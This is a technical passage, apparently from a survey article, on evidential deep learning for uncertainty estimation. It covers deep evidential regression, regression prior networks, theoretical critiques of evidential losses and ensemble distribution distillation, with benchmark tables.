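In practice, networks trained this way do estimate high epistemic uncertainty away from their training data. Meinert and colleagues investigated why by repeating one of the original experiments with 50 networks. Each network learned the curve y = x³ from 1,000 points between −4 and 4, with Gaussian noise that had a constant standard deviation of 3. The epistemic uncertainty rose outside that interval, as Amini and colleagues had found. But the estimated standard deviation of the noise peaked at about 0.7 instead of staying at 3.

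The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so the networks had learned the noise but counted it as epistemic uncertainty. Their α had also settled near 2. With these values, a noise estimate of 0.7 corresponds to ν ≈ 0.03, which attributes less than 3% of the predicted variance to noise in the data.

Meinert and colleagues attribute the useful part of the behaviour to the speed of training. The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error. Where the network fits the curve slowly, errors stay large for longer and ν falls further. The errors of the first few epochs largely determine its final value, because the push weakens as the fit improves. The epistemic uncertainty therefore reflects how quickly the network learned each region. This can be informative, but only relative differences are meaningful.

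The redundant parameters also help by slowing the fall of ν. When Meinert and colleagues attached a similar penalty to a likelihood that did not contain ν, ν fell to almost zero everywhere. In deep evidential regression, ν also affects the width of the Student-t distribution, so a rapid fall would spoil the fit unless β changed with it. The optimiser finds the right width before it moves along the line of equivalent solutions towards lower ν, and by then the errors are small and progress is slow. This implies that the reported split depends partly on when training stops.

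They also re-examined the depth-estimation task using the original code. The width of the Student-t distribution, which the data do determine, worked almost exactly as well as the original epistemic uncertainty, while 1/√ν worked less well. They then trained an ordinary Gaussian network, whose predicted standard deviation became less well calibrated during training but better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Much of the success on depth estimation therefore does not seem to depend on separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

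### Changing the penalty or adding a measurement

The original penalty also requires λ to change with the target's units, because expressing depth in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the penalty by 100 but only adds a constant to the negative log-likelihood. It also lowers ν in noisy regions, where errors are large, even when the network has plenty of data there. Meinert and colleagues proposed dividing the error by the width of the Student-t distribution, which corrects for both problems. They tested a loss of this kind, with a Gaussian in place of the Student-t, on a narrow pulse whose noise had a standard deviation ten times as large on the right as on the left. The epistemic uncertainty was lopsided with the original penalty. The new loss made it roughly symmetric, although it varied more between training runs.

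Other changes address weak gradients. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds a term for inputs in a "high uncertainty area", where the gradients shrink towards zero. The cause resembles that of the zero-evidence problem in classification. The function that keeps α above 1 becomes almost flat as α approaches 1. According to *EviDep* (2026), Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a related contraction of evidence and proposed a regularizer that does not saturate. Such terms can help a network learn from difficult examples, but they add no information about how to divide the variance.

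A stricter option is to tie two of the outputs together. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) imposes 2α = rν with a constant r, which leaves three free outputs for three identifiable quantities. But r then determines how the total variance is split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. In the example, where α = 3 and the total variance is 5, r = 1 gives ν = 6 and an epistemic variance of 0.71, while r = 2 gives ν = 3 and an epistemic variance of 1.25.

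Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, argues that only an independent measurement can settle the matter. If one knows the data variance u and the total variance V, the missing parameters follow from algebra:

β = (α − 1)u and ν = u / (V − u)

With u = 4 and V = 5, these formulas recover β = 8 and ν = 4. Wang applied the idea to simulated CT scans of 32 × 32 pixels. He trained a reconstruction network using the Student-t likelihood alone and then froze it. He simulated 32 noisy scans of each training object at each of five radiation doses, measured how much the reconstruction varied, and trained an extra output to predict this variance from a single scan.

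For 30 new objects, the predicted variances had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.95 with references based on 400 repeated scans. They typically differed from the references by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.6, depending on the dose. Wang ran the experiment once and had no ground truth for the epistemic part. The variation that Wang measured between repeats is also not necessarily the data variance in the model. A network that smoothed every scan into the same image would show no variation between repeats, yet its predictions could be far from the true pixel values.

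### Regression Prior Networks

*Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) uses a target distribution for each input, as in classification. The network outputs a Normal-Wishart distribution over the mean vector and precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) of a multivariate Gaussian, so the method can handle several correlated target values at once. For a single target, this is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution expressed in terms of 1/σ², with the same four parameters.

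The target comes from Bayes' rule, with the observed value y counted τ times. If M is the network's distribution and P₀ is a prior, the reverse KL divergence to this target is

τ · E_M[−ln p(y | μ, σ²)] + KL(M ‖ P₀) + constant

The first term favours parameters that make y likely, and the second keeps the output near the prior. Apart from the weight τ and the sign, this has the form of the evidence lower bound that variational inference maximises. As in classification, τ is 0 for OOD training inputs, so the network is trained to output the prior for them.

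A flat prior would have infinite differential entropy, a difficulty similar to the one that led Amini and colleagues to abandon KL divergence. Malinin and colleagues gave the prior the mean and variance of all the training targets, with an evidence ν of only about 0.01. An unfamiliar input should therefore produce a very uncertain prediction near that mean.

Unlike deep evidential regression, this loss has a unique minimum. If many training inputs resemble x, averaging the loss over their targets gives

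ν = ν₀ + τ and α = α₀ + τ/2

where ν₀ and α₀ belong to the prior. With τ = 100 and targets that vary around their mean with a variance of 4, the data variance is about 4, as it should be, provided the prior has little influence. The epistemic variance is about 0.04 however many such inputs the training set holds, because τ alone sets it, as the target strength does in classification. Shen and colleagues likewise conclude that this objective, and the equivalent one that natural posterior networks use for regression, share the flaw they had proved for classification.

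### Depth estimation with and without OOD data

Malinin and colleagues compared the methods on NYU Depth v2 and on KITTI, a dataset of road scenes. They trained one set of networks on each dataset, and the prior networks used the other dataset as OOD training data. The OOD test images came from the bedroom and church categories of LSUN. The table gives averages over four training runs. Accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The score for OOD detection is the total variance.

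| Training set and test | Single Gaussian network | Ensemble of 5 | Deep evidential regression | Regression Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU, accuracy (%) | 85.2 | 86.2 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| NYU, negative log-likelihood | 5.74 | 0.76 | −1.04 | −1.60 |
| NYU, AUROC for bedrooms (%) | 69.0 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 80.1 |
| NYU, AUROC for churches (%) | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.7 | 99.3 |
| KITTI, accuracy (%) | 92.4 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 92.0 |
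| KITTI, negative log-likelihood | 2.98 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.52 |
| KITTI, AUROC for bedrooms (%) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 99.9 |
| KITTI, AUROC for churches (%) | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 99.4 |

The ensemble predicted depth most accurately, but both second-order methods had better likelihoods. On KITTI, the three methods without OOD data ranked almost every unfamiliar image as more familiar than the road scenes. Malinin and colleagues attribute this to scale, because the networks predicted very short distances for the LSUN images, and errors and variances are both small at short distances. In deep evidential regression, small errors also mean a small penalty, so the network learns to assign high evidence to anything close to the camera. With a measure of disagreement that ignores scale, the ensemble's AUROC rose to 82.2% for bedrooms and 77.9% for churches.

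The prior network's near-perfect results on KITTI were due in large part to training with indoor NYU images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. Its results on NYU were less reliable than the total variance suggests. With mutual information as the score, the AUROC was only 19.9% for bedrooms and 0.3% for churches. Mutual information depends only on the amount of evidence for this distribution, so the network had increased the variance for churches while giving them more evidence than familiar rooms. The loss is meant to make it give unfamiliar images less evidence.

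Malinin and colleagues found the reverse-KL loss hard to train on this task. They suspect a conflict between estimating depth, which relies on local detail, and recognising a different dataset, which requires the whole image. They got more consistent results by training the same kind of network to imitate an ensemble, a method that requires no OOD data.

### An application in particle physics

Physicists have used evidential networks to identify jets of particles and to distinguish between theories, as Haußmann and colleagues note. They have also used them as fast substitutes for lengthy calculations. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* tests this use on collisions in which two gluons produce two photons and another gluon. The network predicts the squared amplitude, which determines how likely each outcome is. The dataset contains 1.1 million simulated events, 70% of which were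 used for training.

The paper compares the original penalty with the constraint 2α = ν. Both versions had a typical relative error of about 0.003%, similar to an ordinary network's, and their data uncertainties were well calibrated. The constraint gave slightly smaller epistemic uncertainties, even though the predictions were almost equally accurate. The training values contained no added noise, so the "data" uncertainty mainly reflected the network's imperfect fit, which a larger network could improve.

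A harder test added noise only to events whose total mass-energy lay near 200 GeV. The version with the penalty did significantly worse, so the detailed comparison used the version with the constraint. With relative noise of 1% or 10%, the evidential network recovered the location and amount of noise. At 0.1% it blurred the edges of the noisy region, and when the region was very narrow it found the boundaries but estimated the amount of noise inaccurately. A repulsive ensemble, whose loss pushes its members apart, recovered the noise almost perfectly in regions as narrow as 1 GeV on either side of the centre. When the noise rose to a sharp peak at 200 GeV, the evidential network followed it roughly but was inaccurate close to the peak, where the ensemble did better.

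## Whether the learned uncertainty measures lack of knowledge

More data of the same kind should reduce epistemic uncertainty. However, researchers have found that for several loss functions, the ideal output depends on the proportions of the labels at an input, not on their number. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published several general arguments that evidential training does not teach a network to measure its epistemic uncertainty. These arguments rest on assumptions that real networks only partly meet, and the outputs can still help flag unfamiliar inputs.

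### One loss behind several methods

Shen and colleagues showed that prior networks, belief matching and posterior networks all minimise the same kind of loss, although their inventors justified them in different ways. Let M be the network's Dirichlet, U the flat Dirichlet, and T_y a target with a concentration of β + 1 for the labelled class y and 1 for every other class. The common loss is

E_in[D(T_y, M)] + γ E_out[D(U, M)]

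where D is the KL divergence in one of its two directions. The term with γ covers OOD training data, and methods that use none set γ to 0.

Belief matching and posterior networks seem to have a different loss, an expected cross-entropy plus a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the flat Dirichlet. But the density of T_y is proportional to p_y^β, so

KL(M ‖ T_y) = β · E_M[−ln p_y] + KL(M ‖ U) + constant

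Dividing by β gives their loss with λ = 1/β, so the posterior network's λ of 0.00001 corresponds to a target strength of 100,000.

With reverse KL, averaging the parameters of the targets gives the ideal output for an input with true class probabilities π, as it did for prior networks:

Dir(1 + βπ₁, …, 1 + βπ_K)

The size of the training set does not appear in this formula.

### Ten labels or a million

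If an input's labels split 60/40 and the target strength is 100, the ideal output is Dir(61, 41). A Bayesian who starts from the flat Dirichlet and counts the labels at this input becomes more certain as the count grows. The table compares the standard deviation of the probability of class 1 under the ideal output and under the Bayesian's posterior.

| Labels at this input | Bayesian posterior | Standard deviation | Ideal evidential output | Standard deviation |
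|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dir(7, 5) | 0.137 | Dir(61, 41) | 0.048 |
| 100 | Dir(61, 41) | 0.048 | Dir(61, 41) | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | Dir(6001, 4001) | 0.005 | Dir(61, 41) | 0.048 |
| 1,000,000 | Dir(600001, 400001) | 0.0005 | Dir(61, 41) | 0.048 |

Training pushes the network toward the certainty that β labels would justify, however many the dataset contains. With β = 100, that certainty is correct only when there are 100 labels. With ten labels the network is overconfident, and with a million its Dirichlet is about 100 times too wide.

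A different measure of uncertainty would not solve the problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) analyses measures of the form E[G(p)] − G(p̄), where G is a convex function. Mutual information is the case where G is negative entropy. These measures are zero only when the second-order distribution puts all its weight on a single list of class probabilities. Dir(61, 41) spreads its weight over many such lists, so its mutual information stays at 0.005 even with unlimited data.

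The estimate of data uncertainty also depends on β, although the true value is a fixed property of the labels. For the 60/40 input, the true entropy is 0.673 nats, but the ideal network's expected entropy is 0.55 at β = 1, 0.64 at β = 10 and 0.67 at β = 100. The error can be much larger when there are many classes. With 100 classes, β = 100 and unanimous labels, the expected entropy is 2.76 nats, but the true value is zero.

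Shen and colleagues found that, in trained networks, mutual information stayed almost constant as they enlarged the training set, even though test accuracy rose. They also found that the estimated data uncertainty changed with λ. By contrast, a network they trained to imitate many models, each fitted to a random subset of the data, became more certain with more data.

### What the formula assumes

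The formula describes a perfectly flexible model at the global minimum of the loss averaged over the whole population of inputs and labels. For a finite training set, one can replace π with the observed label shares. Most image datasets contain each image once, with one label. The minimum at a training image in a two-class problem is therefore Dir(101, 1) or Dir(1, 101), and the precision is still 102.

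A real network cannot fit every label separately, and training usually stops before the minimum. S can therefore carry some information about difficulty, as it did in the reverse-KL networks of Nandy and colleagues. The proof does not rule this out, so the experiment with different training-set sizes is more direct evidence about real networks.

The proof also doesn't cover some evidential losses. Shen and colleagues analyse a version of the original evidential loss that penalises evidence for every class, including the correct one, which Sensoy and colleagues exempt. With the full penalty, the ideal distribution is a bell curve centred on the true class probabilities and cut off at the edges of the simplex. For two classes and λ = 0.01, its standard deviation is about 0.05 regardless of the amount of data.

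The exemption changes the ideal output, but that output still depends only on the label proportions, so one label justifies as much evidence as a million identical ones. The same is true of I-EDL, which the proof also doesn't cover.

Posterior networks have the fixed target, but they multiply the density by the number of training examples in the class. To reach 100,000 units of evidence, a class needs a density of 20 if it has 5,000 images, but only 2 if it has 50,000. The encoder can cancel the effect of extra data if it can adjust the density freely, but if batch normalization or the limits of the density model prevent this, the evidence may still grow with the dataset.

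### Why loss minimisation rewards false certainty

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) studied the simple problem of estimating a coin's unknown probability of heads from repeated tosses. They set two requirements for a loss function. As the number of tosses grows, the learner's average uncertainty should never rise and should fall at some point. With unlimited tosses, the learner should become certain of the true probability.

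A loss that averages squared error or cross-entropy over the second-order distribution fails the requirement on average uncertainty. Both losses are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss over the guesses is at least the loss of the average guess. Spreading out the guesses therefore never lowers the loss. After one coin toss that lands heads, the loss is lowest when the network is completely certain that the coin always lands heads. The result holds for second-order distributions of any shape, including Dirichlets.

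A penalty for departing from a flat prior prevents complete certainty. But Bengs and colleagues point out that this penalty applies once per training example, whereas Bayesian inference uses one prior for the whole dataset. Unlike the influence of a Bayesian prior, the penalty's influence therefore doesn't fade as data accumulate. The penalty can also keep the best output nearly flat even when the true probabilities are known. With cross-entropy and λ = 1, for example, the best output for a coin known to be fair is Dir(1.5, 1.5).

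Bengs and colleagues claimed that a large λ violates the requirement of eventual certainty and that a small λ violates the requirement on average uncertainty. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the differential entropy of an infinitely narrow spike to be 0, when it is minus infinity. Under their own formula, the learner never becomes certain at any λ above 0, which strengthens the claim about large λ. They consider the claim about small λ invalid.

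For cross-entropy, however, the same formula shows that average uncertainty can rise with more data. With β = 100, the best output after one toss of a fair coin is Dir(101, 1) or Dir(1, 101), with a standard deviation of 0.010. After many tosses, it is close to Dir(51, 51), with a standard deviation of 0.049.

In the 2022 paper's simulation, however, the entropy of the best output for a fair coin and λ = 1 fell from 9.6 bits after ten tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. A flat distribution would have 9.97 bits. Bengs and colleagues nevertheless concluded that uncertainty does not decrease with sample size.

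The simulation probably applied the penalty once to the whole sequence of tosses. With λ = 10 and squared error in the probability of heads, a single penalty for all 100,000 tosses gives an entropy of 4.87 bits, which matches the reported value. A penalty on every toss would leave the entropy close to its maximum. The simulation therefore seems to show what happens when λ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of tosses.

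Bengs and colleagues discuss making λ decrease with N, but object that this controls the learner's uncertainty from outside. Bayes' rule gives the right rate of decrease for a coin, but for photographs one would also have to know how many training images count as repetitions of the image in question.

### Can any loss reward an honest report?

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether some other loss could work. For ordinary probability forecasts, the suitable losses are called strictly proper scoring rules. Under squared error or cross-entropy, for example, a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% minimises the expected loss only by reporting 70%. A second-order version would have to ensure that a forecaster whose belief is a distribution Q over class probabilities minimises the expected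 loss only by reporting Q.

The difficulty is that the loss compares the report with a single label. Someone with belief Q expects the next label to be class k with probability p̄ₖ, the mean under Q, whatever the width of Q. The expected loss of a report R is therefore

Σₖ p̄ₖ · L(R, k)

A person who believes Dir(1, 1) and another who believes Dir(50, 50) have the same expected loss for any given report. Therefore, no loss that compares one second-order prediction with one label can make each person's own belief the only best report.

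Bengs and colleagues intend their theorem to apply more widely, to losses under which an honest report need only tie for best. It covers continuous losses that fall if and only if the mean probability of the observed label rises. Under an extra condition, it also covers losses that sometimes favour a report with a lower mean probability for that label. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that these cases do not cover everything. A parallel theorem for regression applies to the loss of deep evidential regression.

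The theorem as stated in the January 2023 version is too strong. The squared error of the mean prediction falls exactly when the mean probability of the observed label rises, yet an honest report does minimise it. Every other report with the same mean also minimises it, so the loss is still useless for learning the width.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that second-order learning has to be Bayesian and needs a prior. A frequentist alternative would require observed class probabilities instead of labels, and they consider such data impossible because each input has only one true list of probabilities. Repeated labels for the same input would supply some of the missing information about a belief. Two independent labels agree with probability 0.67 under Dir(1, 1) but only 0.505 under Dir(50, 50), so a loss that used both labels could distinguish these distributions.

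Shen and colleagues add that the theorem does not apply when a meaningful second-order target is available, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions. A KL divergence can then compare the network's output with that target directly.

### Comparison with retrained networks

If lack of knowledge has no observable true value, researchers need another standard for judging the learned uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues proposed drawing a fresh dataset of N examples, training an ordinary network on it, recording its prediction at an input x, and repeating the process. The predictions form a "reference distribution" whose width shows how much the prediction depends on the particular dataset. They do not call it the ground truth, because it also depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. Estimating it requires drawing new datasets from the source of the data, so they used simulations.

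For any data source, the evidential output provably differs from the reference for some penalty weight λ and some input x. This result is weak because a well-chosen λ might still match the reference everywhere. The 60/40 example suggests that it generally could not. A target strength of 100 gives about the right width where the network has seen the equivalent of 100 similar examples, but the wrong width for rarer or more common inputs. The right strength also changes as the dataset grows.

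In the main simulation, the inputs were single numbers between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of class 1 followed a sine curve. Jürgens and colleagues trained small networks on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and estimated the reference from 100 fresh datasets of each size. Training with expected cross-entropy and no penalty produced a distribution with almost no width. Adding an entropy penalty at λ = 0.01 widened the distribution, but it still differed substantially from the reference at all three sizes, especially where there was no training data. In this test, Shen and colleagues' formula gives an ideal precision of 102 throughout the training range for every dataset size.

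Jürgens and colleagues also trained each method 40 times on the same 1,000 examples. With expected cross-entropy, the alphas were still growing after 15,000 epochs. With the cross-entropy of the mean, which leaves the precision undetermined, the alphas varied widely between runs. The penalty greatly reduced both problems, which supports the view that it mainly stabilises training.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) extends the criticism to deep ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks. The paper divides a model's expected error into noise in the data, bias and variance. It counts bias, the systematic gap between the average prediction and the truth, as epistemic because more knowledge could reduce it. But bias can end up in a network's estimate of the noise. If the noise variance is 1 and every network predicts 3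 when the true mean is 5, the fitted variance will be about 5, because it includes the squared error of 4.

The demonstration used a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise. An ensemble of ten networks smoothed over the oscillations. Its noise estimate absorbed the resulting error, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The ensemble also missed part of the variance because all its members trained on the same data, so their disagreement did not include the effect of a different dataset. A reference built from 20 datasets, with ten training runs on each, showed more variance.

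An ensemble's disagreement is therefore not a ground truth for judging evidential networks. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking bias separately and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. An evidential network's estimate may not even be a lower bound, because after a million labels at the 60/40 input, the ideal output still indicates far more uncertainty than remains.

### Evidence as a score for unfamiliar inputs

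Out-of-distribution detection only requires ranking inputs, so evidence can be useful even if its amount has no statistical meaning. Ulmer and colleagues define evidential deep learning by this use, as a family of methods in which a network can fall back on a uniform prior for unknown inputs. A network could meet that definition even if its evidence did not depend on the size of its training set. It would then measure distributional uncertainty but not the rest of epistemic uncertainty.

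Shen and colleagues interpret evidential networks as energy-based OOD detectors. A detector of this kind from 2020 computes an "energy" from the logits of an ordinary classifier:

energy = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Training lowers the energy on familiar inputs and raises it on unfamiliar ones. If αₖ = exp(zₖ), the energy is −ln S, and the logarithm of the vacuity is ln K plus the energy. Vacuity and energy therefore rank inputs in the same order. Prior network training also sets a lower energy target for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. For ten classes and β = 100, the targets are about −4.6 (ignoring the added 1s) and −2.3, respectively.

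Two experiments support this interpretation. In the first, on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which raised the target to as much as 10,000 units per image. Smaller values of λ generally improved OOD detection, with no sign that the best target matched the amount of relevant data. The second experiment replaced the reverse-KL loss with the squared error on the logarithms of the alphas, which has no Bayesian justification. This change made as little difference on photographs as it had on artificial data, for both OOD and ambiguous images.

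The replacement loss is not equivalent to the original for ambiguous inputs, though. For the 60/40 input and β = 100, its minimum is at about Dir(15.9, 6.3), which gives class 1 a probability of 0.72 instead of the correct 0.6. The similar results show only that benchmark rankings do not depend much on this difference.

The energy interpretation explains prior networks best, because they train on OOD data. In belief matching and the original evidential method, no term raises the energy away from the training inputs, so the interpretation doesn't explain why these methods often detect unfamiliar images. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the scores may act as density estimates in the network's feature space, but they say this needs more research.

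Some practitioners accept the criticism and use evidential learning anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses it to represent uncertainty about how relevant search results are and how their position affects clicks. The paper acknowledges that minimising the loss would not give the distributions the right shape. It relies on an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep them from collapsing to points, and treats their width as a rough proxy for uncertainty. This is reasonable if someone checks the proxy on the task, since the width depends on the penalty and on when training stops.

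### Testing the width of the Dirichlet

The Bayesian derivations published in 2026 still use one prior per training example, so the problem remains. Another response is to test the second-order distribution. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) is about "epistemic calibration" in second-order classification. Ordinary calibration ignores the width of the Dirichlet. One way to test that width is to check whether 95% intervals for a class probability contain the true value 95% of the time.

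The ideal evidential output would usually fail such a test. Suppose a network minimises the reverse-KL loss, with β = 100, on n labels drawn at the 60/40 input. If n = 10, the network's 95% interval contains the true probability of 0.6 only when exactly six of the ten labels are class 1, which happens 25% of the time. If n = 100, the interval contains it about 95% of the time, because the output is then the Bayesian posterior. If n is a million, the interval almost always contains it, but is about 100 times wider than necessary.

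Applying this test to photographs is harder because nobody knows the true class probabilities. Researchers can estimate them by asking many people to label the same image, or they can use simulated data.

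## Learning the Dirichlet from an ensemble

A label identifies the class that occurred, but not how certain a network should be about the class probabilities. An ensemble provides some of that information. Its members' predictions for an input are points on the simplex, and one can fit a Dirichlet to them. A single network can then learn to predict the fitted Dirichlet with only one forward pass per input. The width of this target comes from the disagreement among the ensemble members instead of a hand-chosen constant.

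### Fitting a Dirichlet to several predictions

Maximum likelihood chooses the Dirichlet that gives the members' predictions the highest density. Write ℓₖ for the average of ln pₖ over the members. The loss for one input is then

−ln Γ(S) + Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1) ℓₖ

and its minimum satisfies ψ(αₖ) − ψ(S) = ℓₖ for every class. Apart from a constant, this is the forward KL divergence from the set of predictions to the Dirichlet.

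In prior networks, forward KL pulls the Dirichlet towards two corners at once when labels conflict. If the Dirichlet is instead fitted to an ensemble's predictions, and every member predicts (0.6, 0.4), the best fit is a narrow peak at that point. In *Regression Prior Networks*, Malinin and colleagues argue that forward KL also becomes the appropriate loss for regression once an ensemble provides a predictive distribution for each input.

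The next table fits a Dirichlet to two invented sets of three predictions with the same average.

| | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of class 1 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ | −0.511 and −0.917 | −0.607 and −1.192 |
| Best-fitting Dirichlet | about Dir(540, 360) | about Dir(2.1, 1.4) |
| Precision S | about 900 | 3.4 |
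| Mutual information | 0.0006 | 0.12 |

Adding members with the same spread would make the estimate of S more reliable but would not steadily increase it. More training data can raise S if it makes the members agree more closely.

### Ensemble Distribution Distillation

Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another model. The ordinary version trains the student on the ensemble's average prediction, which discards the disagreement. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, trained the student on all the members' predictions with the likelihood loss above. Their procedure has four steps:

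1. Train 100 networks on the same labelled data with different random seeds.
2. Run every training image through all 100 networks and store the class probabilities.
3. Smooth each stored probability to (1 − γ)pₖ + γ/K, with γ = 0.0001. Without this step, a probability that the computer rounds to 0 would have an infinite logarithm.
4. Train one network to output a Dirichlet that fits the stored predictions.

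The last step needs temperature annealing to work well on photographs. Most members' predictions lie near a corner of the simplex, while an untrained student's Dirichlet is centred near the middle, so the two barely overlap. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales therefore divided the logits of both the members and the student by a temperature T. At T = 10, a two-class prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.61. They held T at 10 for the first part of training and then lowered it gradually to 1, which restored the members' original disagreement.

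The experiments used VGG16 networks. The table gives classification error, calibration error and AUROC in per cent. The OOD detection score is entropy for the single network and ordinary distillation, and mutual information for the other two.

| Test | Single network | Ensemble of 100 | Ordinary distillation | Distribution distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classification error | 8.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
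| CIFAR-100, classification error | 30.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100, calibration error | 9.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN, AUROC | 91.3 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-100 against LSUN, AUROC | 75.6 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, AUROC | 70.5 | 81.7 | 68.5 | 77.2 |

In the two CIFAR-100 detection tests, distribution distillation kept more than half of the ensemble's advantage over a single network, while ordinary distillation kept none of it. The information about disagreement among the ensemble's members therefore mattered in these tests.

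The student can also learn from unlabelled images from other datasets, because the ensemble can make predictions for any image. With CIFAR-10 images added to the CIFAR-100 training set, the student's AUROC against TinyImageNet rose to 80.5%. A reverse-KL prior network with the same extra images reached 72.7%. It was trained to treat every CIFAR-10 image as unfamiliar, whereas the student's targets depended on how much the ensemble members disagreed about each image. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, with CIFAR-100 as the extra data, the prior network did better, reaching 95.8% compared with the student's 90.6%.

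Distillation reduces computation only at prediction time. On CIFAR-10, each of the 100 ensemble members trained for 45 epochs and the student for 90, for a total of 4,590 epochs. Storing the networks can also be a problem. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the same loss to about 100,000 networks sampled from an approximate Bayesian posterior, and trains the student without keeping all the samples.

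### Why many classes break the likelihood loss

Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get the likelihood loss to start converging on tasks with 1,000 or more classes. They traced the problem to the gradient on each logit, which for αₖ = exp(zₖ) is

αₖ · [ψ(αₖ) − ψ(S) − ℓₖ]

The logarithm in ℓₖ gives great weight to differences among tiny probabilities. In their example, an untrained student has every alpha equal to 1, and the target prediction gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 equally among the others. With 1,000 classes, the size of the gradient is as follows.

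| Loss | Likely class | Each unlikely class | All 999 unlikely classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.0 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Dirichlet likelihood | 7.5 | 8.6 | 8,600 |
| Reverse KL to a Dirichlet target | 164,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

Under the Dirichlet likelihood, the unlikely classes together have more than 1,000 times the gradient of the likely one. Training therefore mostly teaches the student whether a very unlikely class has a probability of one in a million or one in ten million. The absolute sizes in the last row matter less than the ratio between them, because rescaling the loss changes the sizes but not the ratio.

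The repair has two parts. Ryabinin and colleagues first summarise the members' predictions in a "proxy" Dirichlet with a precision taken from a standard approximation:

S̃ = (K − 1) / (2 Σₖ p̄ₖ [ln p̄ₖ − ℓₖ])

αₖ = p̄ₖ S̃ + 1

Here p̄ₖ is the members' average probability for class k. The sum in the denominator is the average KL divergence from the mean prediction to the members' predictions, so it grows with disagreement. In the two invented examples, S̃ is about 900 when the members agree and 3.0 when they disagree. The added 1 keeps the alphas out of the range where the digamma function and its derivative change very steeply. It also pulls the target towards an even split. In the example with disagreement, this moves the mean for class 1 from 0.60 to 0.56.

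The student then minimises the reverse KL divergence to this proxy. With one Dirichlet target per input, forward and reverse KL have the same minimum, so the direction affects only how training reaches it. Forward KL to the proxy has the same imbalance as the likelihood loss. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) still describes the proxy as the remedy for convergence problems with many classes.

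On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, Ryabinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks into one student. Accuracy was 75.9% for a single network, 79.0% for the ensemble and 77.1% for the student. The student's calibration error was 1.6%, lower than the ensemble's 2.3%. They also distilled ten English–German translation models, which choose each word fragment from a vocabulary of 40,000. The student scored 29.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 28.8 for a single model and 30.1 for the ensemble.

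### Distilling models trained on different subsets

Shen and colleagues argue that faithful epistemic uncertainty requires uncertainty about the model. They designed bootstrap distillation to include the effect of the choice of training data, which disagreement within an ordinary ensemble does not reflect. They trained 100 networks, each on a random subset containing 80% of the training images, then distilled them with forward KL and temperature annealing. The idea resembles the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, but with subsets instead of fresh datasets.

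Because the subsets overlap heavily, the models' predictions differ too little in simple cases. Suppose each model's prediction is the share of class 1 among the labels it saw at an input, and the full dataset has 100 labels there, split 60/40. The predicted share has a standard deviation of 0.025 across random subsets of 80 labels, but would have one of 0.049 across fresh datasets of 100. A Dirichlet fitted to the subsets has a precision of about 400, compared with 102 for a Bayesian who counts the labels. With 10,000 labels, the two precisions are about 40,000 and 10,002. The fitted precision grows with the data, as it should, but is about four times too high. Using subsets of half the data would roughly remove the discrepancy. In real networks, random starting weights may add to the spread.

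The table gives AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with mutual information as the score. Belief matching trains directly on labels. The "distilled dropout" student is trained to match 100 dropout passes through one network, a teacher that needs much less compute than an ensemble.

| OOD test set | Belief matching | Distilled ensemble | Distilled dropout | Bootstrap distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
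| SVHN | 97.5 | 95.8 | 89.1 | 97.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 93.6 | 92.7 | 87.9 | 94.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 87.4 | 89.0 | 83.9 | 89.6 |
| Corrupted test images | 98.8 | 95.7 | 90.3 | 98.2 |

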